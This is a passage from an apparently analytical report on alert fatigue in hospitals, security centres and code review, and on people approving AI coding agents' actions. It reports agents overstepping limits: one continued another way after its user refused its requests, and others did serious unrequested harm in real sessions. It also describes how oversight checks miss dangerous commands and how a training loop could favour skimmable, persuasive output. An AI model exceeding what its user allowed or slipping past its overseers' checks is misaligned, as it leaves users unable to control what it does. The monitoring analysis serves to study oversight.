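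Doctors consistently found alerts tiring only when they struggled with them. Many considered quick clicks efficient, and some said that alerts they dismissed at once were still useful reminders. Response times are therefore hard to interpret. A doctor who takes two seconds may have recognised a familiar warning correctly or missed something important, while one who takes thirty may be thinking carefully or confused by the wording. Newton and colleagues conclude that dismissal rates and response times are not enough to measure alert fatigue, and recommend also asking clinicians.

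The interviews support some of the New York findings. The doctors minded repetitive and irrelevant alerts, and getting several at once. One said there could be up to ten in a single patient encounter. They rarely complained about the number of alerts itself.

Clinicians with more visits per year did not accept fewer reminders, but several doctors said in interviews that they coped with alerts until they were busy, for instance on ward rounds or when covering several wards at night. Both could be true, because a yearly visit count doesn't show how pressure rises and falls within a shift.

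Some doctors also described getting used to alerts. One said that no colour or typeface keeps working once an alert has popped up 20 times in a day. Another had become more careful after making a mistake, but slipped back when nothing went wrong for a while. Ancker and colleagues looked for a decline over months in how doctors responded to reminders they might see once per patient. They could therefore have missed a decline that happens within a day or starts again after each mistake.

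Colleagues also influenced how doctors responded to alerts, which a log of one person's clicks would not show. New doctors saw colleagues dismiss alerts with annoyance and followed their example. Alerts that went to a whole team got little attention because, as one doctor put it, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". Doctors also had to divide their attention between alerts and pagers, phone calls, emails and WhatsApp messages, so a hospital could halve the alerts in its records system and still leave its doctors overwhelmed.

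Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 volunteers from urban hospitals about their own behaviour. The researchers had no logs to check the accounts against, and people may not know which alerts they failed to notice. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Alerts that nobody opens

Hospital alerts often interrupt doctors, who at least have to close them. In a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's computers, alerts usually go into a queue and may stay there. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* therefore defines an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes any decision.

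Complaints about false alerts are common in cybersecurity. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites a study of analysts' views by Alahmadi and colleagues (2022), titled *99% False Positives*. Even a good detector can easily reach that figure when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's software examines a million events a day, 10 of which belong to an attack. If it catches all 10 and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 1,000, it will still raise about 1,010 alerts, and 99% of them will be false.

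If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, the day's alerts take 84 hours, more than ten analysts can work in an eight-hour shift. A team of five would leave over half of the alerts unopened even if every analyst paid full attention.

This would probably count as alert fatigue under the security survey's definition, which covers any site where the uninvestigated rate, the analysts' false positives or the decline in their decisions exceeds the site's tolerance. But a team that runs out of hours has a different problem from one that no longer believes its alerts. Hiring six more analysts would clear the first team's backlog but might not help the second team at all. A manager can't tell which problem a team has from the uninvestigated rate, which would fall to zero if an analyst closed every alert unread.

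## What do people catch when they approve an AI agent's actions?

An approval prompt from a programming agent holds up the work until somebody answers it, unlike a security alert, which an analyst can leave in the queue. But the user can approve the action without reading the prompt. When Anthropic tested 1,053 people in 2026, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command.

### What the prompt shows

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can list and search files without asking, but it asks before changing a file or running most other commands. Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (npm test) and a request to proceed. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, switch to auto mode (where a classifier checks the actions instead), or refuse.

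If the user chooses not to be asked again, the program saves a rule that also covers later sessions on the same project. One click can therefore authorise hundreds of later actions, none of which will appear in a count of approvals.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. If the user gives a reason, the agent carries on and may try something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, describes an interviewee whose agent continued another way after they refused several requests. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. Counting each refusal as a correction would overstate what the interviewee achieved.

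Even a careful reader may learn little from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both). For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains, so the user would have to open the script to judge it.

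According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show the user a raw command on a single line, and some ask only whether to allow "this action". Written plans and previews of changes give people more information, but products mostly use them for approving whole plans and file edits, not individual commands.

### One dangerous command per tester

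Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the test with 1,053 people. Anthropic hired these professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, a seeded error like the airport's planted threats. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

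The testers blocked the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6% (with a 95% interval of 12% to 16%). Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
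| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person and the check both caught 137 commands, and both missed another 110. Adding the check to the person's review raises the total caught from 143 to 943. Adding the person's review to the check raises it from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The human contribution is therefore 143 commands compared with an agent that has no safeguard, and 6 compared with an agent that has the check.

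People also did worse on the commands that the check missed. They blocked 5% of those (6 of 116), compared with 15% of the others (137 of 937). If people's misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A shortfall that large is unlikely to be luck. Some commands probably looked harmless, so both missed them. A second reviewer is most useful when it misses different cases from the first. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 116 misses might come from one or two of them, and the comparison would be much weaker than it appears.

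Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and answering a prompt takes five seconds. Without the check, a user who performs like the testers catches one dangerous command per 74,000 prompts or so, which takes about 100 hours. With the check in place, the user adds one catch per 1.75 million prompts or so, which takes about 2,400 hours. At $50 an hour, each extra catch costs about $120,000. That price might be worth paying to protect the $1 million customer database, but not to save an afternoon's work.

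### Later in the session

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. One would expect this decline if people tire of prompts or learn that nothing bad ever appears in them.

But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, who would probably have missed the command at any point. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the switch, so some of the decline may reflect which testers reached the later prompts.

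The design also can't show whether about one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads about one prompt in seven. The difference matters to an employer, who could find the careful people and send them the important approvals in the first case, but would gain nothing by choosing between people in the second. Planting several commands for each tester would help to distinguish the two cases, although someone who had just caught one command would probably watch for more.

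### How far the testers resemble real users

Real users may catch more harmful actions than the testers did, because they have more to lose. A developer who approves the wrong deletion can lose a week's work. The testers had no stake in the code, and because they worked in a disposable environment, they might reasonably have assumed that nothing there could do harm.

There are also reasons to expect developers to catch less than the testers did. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. They saw one dangerous command per session, far more than most developers encounter, and people miss more targets when targets are rarer. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike a script with a harmless name. This may have made the check look better than it is, too. It missed 11% of the planted commands, but it had missed 17% of the 52 real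 dangerous actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

Like the airport data, the study has no false alarm rate, so it gives no intervention yield for either the testers or the check.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14. An independent group should repeat the study, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Even if developers with something to lose caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch 54%, well short of auto mode's 89%. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant approvals but points out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through.

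The comparison is with an average user clicking through prompts. Nobody measured how well a specialist would do by reading every command before it runs on a live system. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Prompts and plans

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since nearly all the commands are harmless. However, people's responses to the planted commands suggest that they approve prompts out of habit.

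The same users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those the agent presents for approval before starting work. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, and mostly concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best, while a permission prompt comes in the middle of the work and concerns a technical detail. The difference suggests that people still object when they can answer the question, although nobody has checked how many of the rejected plans were bad.

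People also often object to something other than the risky actions that approval prompts are meant to catch. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervene, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

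Users refuse about 300 of every 10,000 approval prompts. If only one of those 10,000 is dangerous, users must have some other reason for almost all of their refusals. Many may be useful corrections, but a team that counted every refusal as a danger averted would be wrong about nearly all of them.

The 97% also leaves out every action that never reached a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading such choices as a sign of growing trust, because people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

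### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who read an agent's code closely also read its commands closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Reviewing the code can't make up for careless approvals, because some actions leave no trace in the code. If an agent reads a file of passwords and sends them to an outside service, the finished program may still look perfect. Developers were most careful about requests to read sensitive files, but 21% still often approved these without close review, and 36% did so for access to the internet or connected tools. Only 20% kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, so most would have trouble finding out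 later what they had allowed.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may lead to more incidents, or people who give agents more freedom may see more go wrong. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless.

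Developers who granted agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. But developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the changed code were less likely to skip close review when approving four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

These percentages come from volunteers' own accounts of their behaviour. The researchers recruited them mainly through social media and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The true rates of inattentive approval could well be higher, because most people would rather describe themselves as careful than careless.

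### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. From May to June 2026, it took sessions flagged by its safety system from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, about the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

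These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions, perhaps because the agent does more in auto mode before anyone looks. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would contain serious harm, so manual approval would be slightly safer. If the system flagged the same share of sessions in each mode, auto mode would be much safer. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions was flagged in either mode.

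The users had also chosen their own modes. Someone who works on a live database might keep manual approval because mistakes there can do serious harm, so any mistake would count as severe. Beginners might stay in manual mode because it was the default, and give vaguer instructions, so more of the agent's actions would count as unrequested. Either pattern would raise the manual figure even if the two safeguards worked equally well. Users' choices could also raise the auto figure, if the keenest users of auto mode gave their agents the most dangerous jobs.

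People also didn't review every action in manual mode, because many users had written broad rules that let commands through without a prompt. Auto mode sets such rules aside and checks the commands anyway. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from actions that users were never asked to approve. That would be a good reason to prefer auto mode, but it wouldn't show that people miss dangers when they are prompted.

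Randomly assigning users to one mode or the other would remove most of these doubts. Anthropic's change of default allows a rougher comparison. Individual and team plans switched in August, while Enterprise plans kept the old default for a time, so a researcher could compare how the rate of serious harm changed in each group. The researcher would need the total number of sessions as well as the number flagged, and would have to check that nothing else changed for only one group.

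### Interruptions and corrections

Approval prompts capture only the interventions that the software asks for. In 2025, Chip Huyen, who built a tool for analysing Claude Code's logs, counted unprompted interventions. Continue's *Intervention Rates Are the New Build Times* reports that Huyen interrupted or corrected the agent in 24.5% of 1,746 commands. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% depending on the task.

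The logs cover one person's work, so the large number of commands is weak evidence about other users. The range is also wide, so the average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The logs were still useful to Huyen. In 35% of errors, the agent couldn't find the file or function it needed, so Huyen reorganised the code to make things easier to find, and the average task went from 8 steps to 7.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Their figures, like Anthropic's figures for new and experienced users, show how much the rate depends on what one counts:

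| Source | What counts | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huyen | Interruptions and corrections | 24.5% of commands |
| Anthropic | Interruptions, from new to experienced users | 5% to 9% of turns |
| Baumann and colleagues | Interruptions | 4.5% of turns |
| Baumann and colleagues | Corrections, rejections and failure reports after the agent has finished | 45.7% of turns |

Most objections in the open-source sessions came after the agent had finished its turn. A badly written function can still be fixed at that point, but it may be too late to stop a deletion. Interrupting the agent may also come too late, because a destructive command can finish before the user has read it. Even an alert user gives up the chance to prevent this kind of harm by switching from approving actions to watching them.

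Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a sign that they monitor the agent actively instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but the comparison is between different people. It includes only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have interrupted more from the start. Anthropic also notes that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small compared with the growth in automatic approval.

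People can object often and still miss hidden faults. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back about equally often whether they wrote some of the code themselves or left practically all of it to the agent. Yet sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when person and agent shared the writing. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users complain about problems they can see, such as a button that doesn't work, and security flaws aren't visible to them.

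As with disengagements in self-driving cars, a falling intervention rate can mean that the agent has improved or that the person is watching less closely. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned real coding sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, and the agents that solved more tasks received far fewer corrections from that user. Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Inattention alone wouldn't have made the agent more successful, so better software is the likelier explanation, although Anthropic's own model judged which tasks had succeeded.

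An agent can reduce the need for interruptions by asking when it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in the open-source sessions, Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The two groups of users and their tasks may differ, and neither study shows whether the agent asked at the right moments.

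### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies build agents in ways that make effective human oversight harder. An approver has to remember the agent's plan, understand what it has already done, and foresee what the next command will do, all while doing their own work. The agent also produces text faster than anyone can read it. Telling users to check carefully doesn't give them the time or information to do so.

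More broadly, they claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an agent do the work get less practice at it, so they gradually lose the skill they need to notice the agent's mistakes. Beginners may never acquire that skill. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, arguing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails.

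Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write that way. Users find such text harder to question, so they approve more of it, and the next round of training strengthens the tendency. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers can count approvals more easily than they can tell which ones were careful.

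Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise the next step of a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They argue that clearer explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because a tired user won't read those either and a fluent explanation can create unwarranted trust. They therefore want employers to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice at doing the work without AI.

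Some parts of this argument have better support than others. The planted-command study and the developer survey both fit the claim that people approve without looking. The evidence that AI use erodes skills comes largely from other activities, such as writing essays, and Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session could be tiredness, which a night's sleep would cure. Researchers could test this by planting another command the next morning, and again after several months of daily use. If the rate returned to 17% each morning, shorter sessions would help, but if the morning rate fell over the months, rest wouldn't be enough.

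## How can alerts be reduced without losing the important ones?

An alert is worth raising when

chance of a real problem × harm avoided > cost of the interruption

At the insurance office's usual costs ($5 to open an alert, $200 for a wrong letter), the threshold is 2.5% if the reviewer fixes every error that alerts point to. If the reviewer fixes only half of them, a real alert avoids $100 of harm on average and the threshold doubles to 5%. An alert about something the reviewer would have noticed anyway avoids no harm.

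Suppose the program that scans the letters also rates how suspicious each one looks. Of the 585 alerts it raises per 10,000 letters, it rates 100 high (60 of them real), 185 medium (24 real) and 300 low (6 real).

| Alerts shown | Number | Real | Positive predictive value | Catch rate | Savings minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 585 | 90 | 15% | 90% | $15,075 |
| High and medium | 285 | 84 | 29% | 84% | $15,375 |
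| High only | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% | $11,500 |

The office does best by dropping only the low-rated alerts, since just 2% of them are real. If it also drops the medium ones, the positive predictive value doubles again, but another 24 wrong letters go out and the office is $3,875 worse off. Raising a threshold usually increases both the positive predictive value and the number of missed errors, so a higher positive predictive value alone doesn't show that the change was an improvement.

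The table's figures hold only if the reviewer opens every alert and fixes every error. If the reviewer opened 70% of the alerts on a list of 585 but 90% on a list of 285, the shorter list would lead to about 76 corrections instead of 63. Cutting alerts can increase the number of errors people catch, but only if they respond to a larger share of the alerts that are left.

### A hospital that raised its threshold

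Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore hoped for such an improvement in January 2014, when it stopped showing "intermediate" drug-interaction alerts and kept the "severe" ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. These are the figures for orders that raised a single alert:

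| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Orders cancelled in response | 398 | 175 |
| Share of alerts accepted | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but clinicians cancelled 223 fewer orders.

Clinicians may not have become more attentive. The researchers couldn't tell which of the earlier alerts were severe, but if about 4,461 were, and clinicians accepted 175 of those, then the acceptance rate for severe alerts was already 3.9%. The hospital had also hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to its other alerts, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. The change may still have been right, because it prevented many interruptions and the study didn't measure whether any patient came to harm.

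### Removing repeats

Showing a doctor a warning they have already considered usually adds little. At the hospital whose doctors dismissed 98.9% of drug-allergy alerts, patients with alerts had an average of 11 each, and 70% of the alerts were for a drug the patient had received before. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* suggests that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts.

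The lower figure is safer because it covers only patients who received the drug after staff had recorded the allergy. The higher figure adds patients who had received it only before then, and for some of them that dose may have caused the recorded reaction. Even a later dose is only indirect evidence that the patient tolerates the drug, because doctors who dismiss nearly every alert may have given it without thinking about the allergy. The software should at least check that no reaction followed. The study estimated how many alerts such a rule would remove but didn't test it on patients.

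*Drug Interaction Alerts Overload?* reports a narrower proposal. After a doctor dismisses an interaction alert, the software would temporarily stop showing that doctor the same alert for the same patient and pair of drugs. Other doctors would still see it. It would be sensible to show the first doctor the alert again if the dose or the patient's condition changed.

### Repairing faulty alerts

A few faulty alerts can cause a large share of dismissals. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted hospital staff at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023, and found that 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all dismissals.

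The most dismissed alert prompted doctors to check a new patient's list of home medications. Pharmacists do part of this job, and the alert fired whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Another prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, but it fired because of old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason for admission. Better timing or better data could fix both. Four of the eight most dismissed long-standing alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements, so the hospital may not have been free to remove them.

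In April 2023, staff began dismissing one alert much more often, although nobody had changed its software. The alert warned them when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection, and the increase came around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. An alert that works well today can become a problem because of a decision made in another department.

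Vanderbilt University Medical Center recruited its own clinicians to look for such faults. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme, called "Clickbusters". Participants chose an alert, read the comments people had left when dismissing it, looked at a sample of cases, checked the medical evidence and proposed a change. Over two three-month rounds in 2020, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They modified 42, turned off 10 and left 32 unchanged. One participant replaced a pop-up about children's blood pressure with a small mark beside the reading in the patient's chart.

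The programme cut the hospital's alerts by about 71,000 a week, or 15%. Of these, 40,813 came from one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness, which a primary care doctor had picked out. The other 51 changes together removed about 6% of the hospital's alerts. The total includes alerts that appear on the screen without interrupting anyone, which made up over 90% of Vanderbilt's alerts before the programme.

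McCoy and colleagues allowed for seasonal changes and the pandemic by comparing the modified alerts with unmodified ones. But they counted alerts, not harm to patients, so they showed that clinicians can find many alerts to remove but didn't show that every removal was safe. The programme gave a prize for the most clicks removed, which could tempt someone to switch off a useful alert. The main prizes were better designed, because participants earned the most points for evaluating their change afterwards.

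### Retiring warnings that nobody acts on

Google allows at most 10% of the automated warnings shown in code review to be unhelpful. Its Tricorder system runs programs that look for likely mistakes in new code and show warnings while a colleague reviews it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* calls an unhelpful warning an "effective false positive" and defines it as one after which the developer takes no positive action. This includes correct warnings that the developer doesn't understand, but not mistaken warnings that lead someone to tidy up the code.

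To enforce the limit, Google shows two buttons beside a warning, "Please fix" and "Not useful". If too many of the clicks on an analyser's warnings are "Not useful", the Tricorder team disables the analyser until its author improves it. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and there were 250 "Not useful" clicks. Google puts the overall rate of effective false positives at just below 5%. The true rate could be higher, because a warning that someone ignores without clicking either button is an effective false positive by definition but doesn't affect the click ratio.

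Complaints can also be a reason to fix a warning instead of removing it. About once a week, developers complained that a warning about too many arguments in a line of code was wrong. The warning was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the developers had used others. The complaints stopped once the message explained this.

Google used to let each developer hide warnings they disliked. When it removed that option, many developers complained, and their complaints exposed faults that the settings had hidden, such as a checker for one programming language that was also running on files in another. Letting people mute their own alerts makes them happier, but it hides problems that the people who maintain the alerts need to know about.

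A 10% limit would be far too strict for the insurance office. Even among its high-rated alerts, only 60% are real, so the office would have to switch the program off and lose more than $15,000 in savings. A strict limit suits Google because testing and human review may still catch what its analysers miss, and developers who lose trust in the warnings may ignore all of them. The limit also doesn't measure missed faults. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, from Amazon, makes a similar point about the share of warnings that developers fix. That share identifies bad rules well, but nobody can calculate a catch rate for a large company's code without knowing all the faults in it.

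### Interrupting only for the gravest dangers

A hospital can display less serious alerts less forcefully instead of removing them. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. One displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked orders that triggered the most severe ones. The other treated all alerts the same.

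| Alerts accepted | Ranked by severity | Not ranked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% is mostly a result of the block, since doctors couldn't go ahead. It would have been 100% even if some of those patients had needed the combination. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence about attention, because doctors could choose how to respond. Still, the hospitals weren't randomly assigned to use the ranking, so they may have differed in other ways.

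Making an alert harder to dismiss doesn't guarantee that doctors will follow it. In *Drug Interaction Alerts Overload?*, doctors had to ask a pharmacist for a password to prescribe a forbidden drug combination, but they still overrode the alerts at a high rate. They had heard the pharmacist's reasons, so at least some of them probably judged that the patient needed both drugs.

The best evidence for showing only serious alerts comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a panel of specialists and pharmacists considered only 62% of the potential drug interaction alerts relevant to intensive care. The units switched, in random order, to software that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations given per 1,000 doses fell by 12% after adjustment. *Tailored Computerized Decision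 Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2024) reports that monitoring also improved when doctors couldn't avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

Unlike the Baltimore study, this trial measured what patients received. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. In the other four, the trial compared a few relevant alerts with none, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts rather than from cutting them.

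### Sending the rest to a digest

Alerts that don't justify an interruption can go into a list to be read later, but people often don't read it. In 2006 Google began checking its whole codebase every night and put the results on a dashboard, but few engineers used it because it was outside their normal work. In 2009 it set aside a week for hundreds of engineers to go through the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and fixed 640, or 16%. Many of the remaining faults were real but not important enough to fix.

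At Facebook, the share of warnings that developers fixed rose to over 70% when the company began showing the warnings during code review, TechBeacon reports. The analysis did not change, so the increase came from when and where developers saw the results.

A digest is therefore most useful if reading it is part of somebody's job and the problems can wait. The insurance office could sort its 300 low-rated alerts by template and send them to the person who maintains the templates. If most of the six wrong letters share one faulty clause, that person might find it in a few minutes, whereas opening every letter would cost $1,500. Correcting the clause would protect future customers, but the six letters would already have gone out.

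### Adding context

Redesigning an alert can also make it more useful without making it rarer. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a randomised comparison of two alerts that prompted doctors to prescribe beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs. One was a commercial product, and researchers designed the other to follow established good practice. Doctors engaged with the redesigned alert 62% of the time instead of dismissing it outright, compared with 28% for the commercial one. They prescribed the drug after 15 of 106 redesigned alerts and none of the 59 commercial ones.

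The redesigned alert appeared more often and for more patients than the original, which led to no prescriptions. A manager who judged alerts only by their number would therefore have preferred the original. However, the numbers are small, and several alerts often concerned the same patient.

### Asking once about a plan

An AI agent can ask for approval of its plan at the start instead of asking before every command. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual permission prompts, which suggests that they think more carefully about plans. But approval of a broad plan may not cover a particular risky step. Anthropic describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

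Auto mode's check has trouble with the same distinction. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A plan should therefore name the files and systems the agent may change and any steps it can't undo, and the agent should ask again before going beyond them. Steps that are easy to reverse may not need a question. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can review those edits later.

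### A filter in two stages

Anthropic's March 2026 account of auto mode gives figures for both sides of the trade-off between interruptions and missed dangers. A fast check, instructed to block when in doubt, examines each action. A slower check re-examines whatever the fast one flagged.

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Wrong blocks per 10,000 harmless actions | 850 | 40 |
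| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

If every block interrupted a person, the slower check would cause 810 fewer interruptions per 10,000 harmless actions. But it would let through about 10 more of every 100 dangerous actions, although that figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases.

Whether the slower check is worth using depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the check avoids about 7,800 interruptions for each additional dangerous action it misses. If each interruption costs $1, the check is worth using unless a missed dangerous action costs more than about $7,800 on average. If one action in 100 is dangerous, it avoids only about 77 interruptions per additional miss, and the break-even cost falls to about $77.

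This calculation assumes that no dangerous action goes ahead once it is flagged. Suppose instead that a person reviews each flagged action and refuses only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. With the fast check alone, the person would see 93.4% of the dangerous actions and stop 12.7% of all dangerous actions. With both checks, the person would see 83% and would have to refuse 15.3% of those to stop as many. If facing 40 false alarms instead of 850 made people slightly more careful, so that they refused more than 15.3%, the slower check would improve safety as well as save time.

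A filter can also remove alerts about real attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model decided which security alerts analysts should see. It cut false alerts from about 33 a day to 3, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack, depending on the run. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had originally detected disappeared from the analysts' queue, and the analysts would have had no sign that any were missing.

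### Learning from past dismissals

Companies have plenty of records of which alerts people dismissed, but a filter trained on them may hide important alerts, because people may have dismissed some they should not have ignored.

In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, doctors dismissed 78% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged only 12% of those dismissals appropriate. At those rates, doctors would dismiss 780 of every 1,000 kidney alerts, and about 686 of those dismissals would be inappropriate. A filter that suppressed every kidney alert would match the doctors' decisions 78% of the time, but measuring its accuracy that way would count the 686 inappropriate dismissals as successes.

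The mistakes would then be hard to discover, because nobody responds to an alert that the filter hides, so the records contain no new evidence that it mattered. This is the selective labels problem again. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* warns of "suppression drift" and of blind spots that attackers control. For example, an attacker could trigger the same harmless alert every day until analysts dismiss it by habit and the filter learns to hide it, and then begin the real attack.

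Clinicians disagree about which alerts are safe to turn off. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) showed 18 doctors and 6 pharmacists at a Dutch hospital 24 frequently dismissed drug interaction alerts and asked which ones the hospital could safely turn off everywhere. They weren't unanimous about any alert, and no more than 13 of the 24 supported turning off any one of them. Some of the disagreement was justified because departments differed in which patients they monitored routinely, and a warning that was redundant on one ward could be necessary on another. This favours turning an alert off for particular wards rather than for the whole hospital.

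The alerts that people dismissed most also got the most votes for removal. Frequent dismissal could be a good sign that an alert is useless, or people could want an alert removed because they see it constantly.

*REFINE* (2026), a system that learns from security analysts' decisions, treats such disagreements as legitimate differences in judgment. Its makers accept that it learns one organisation's habits rather than a general standard of security. It would therefore learn the organisation's bad habits too.

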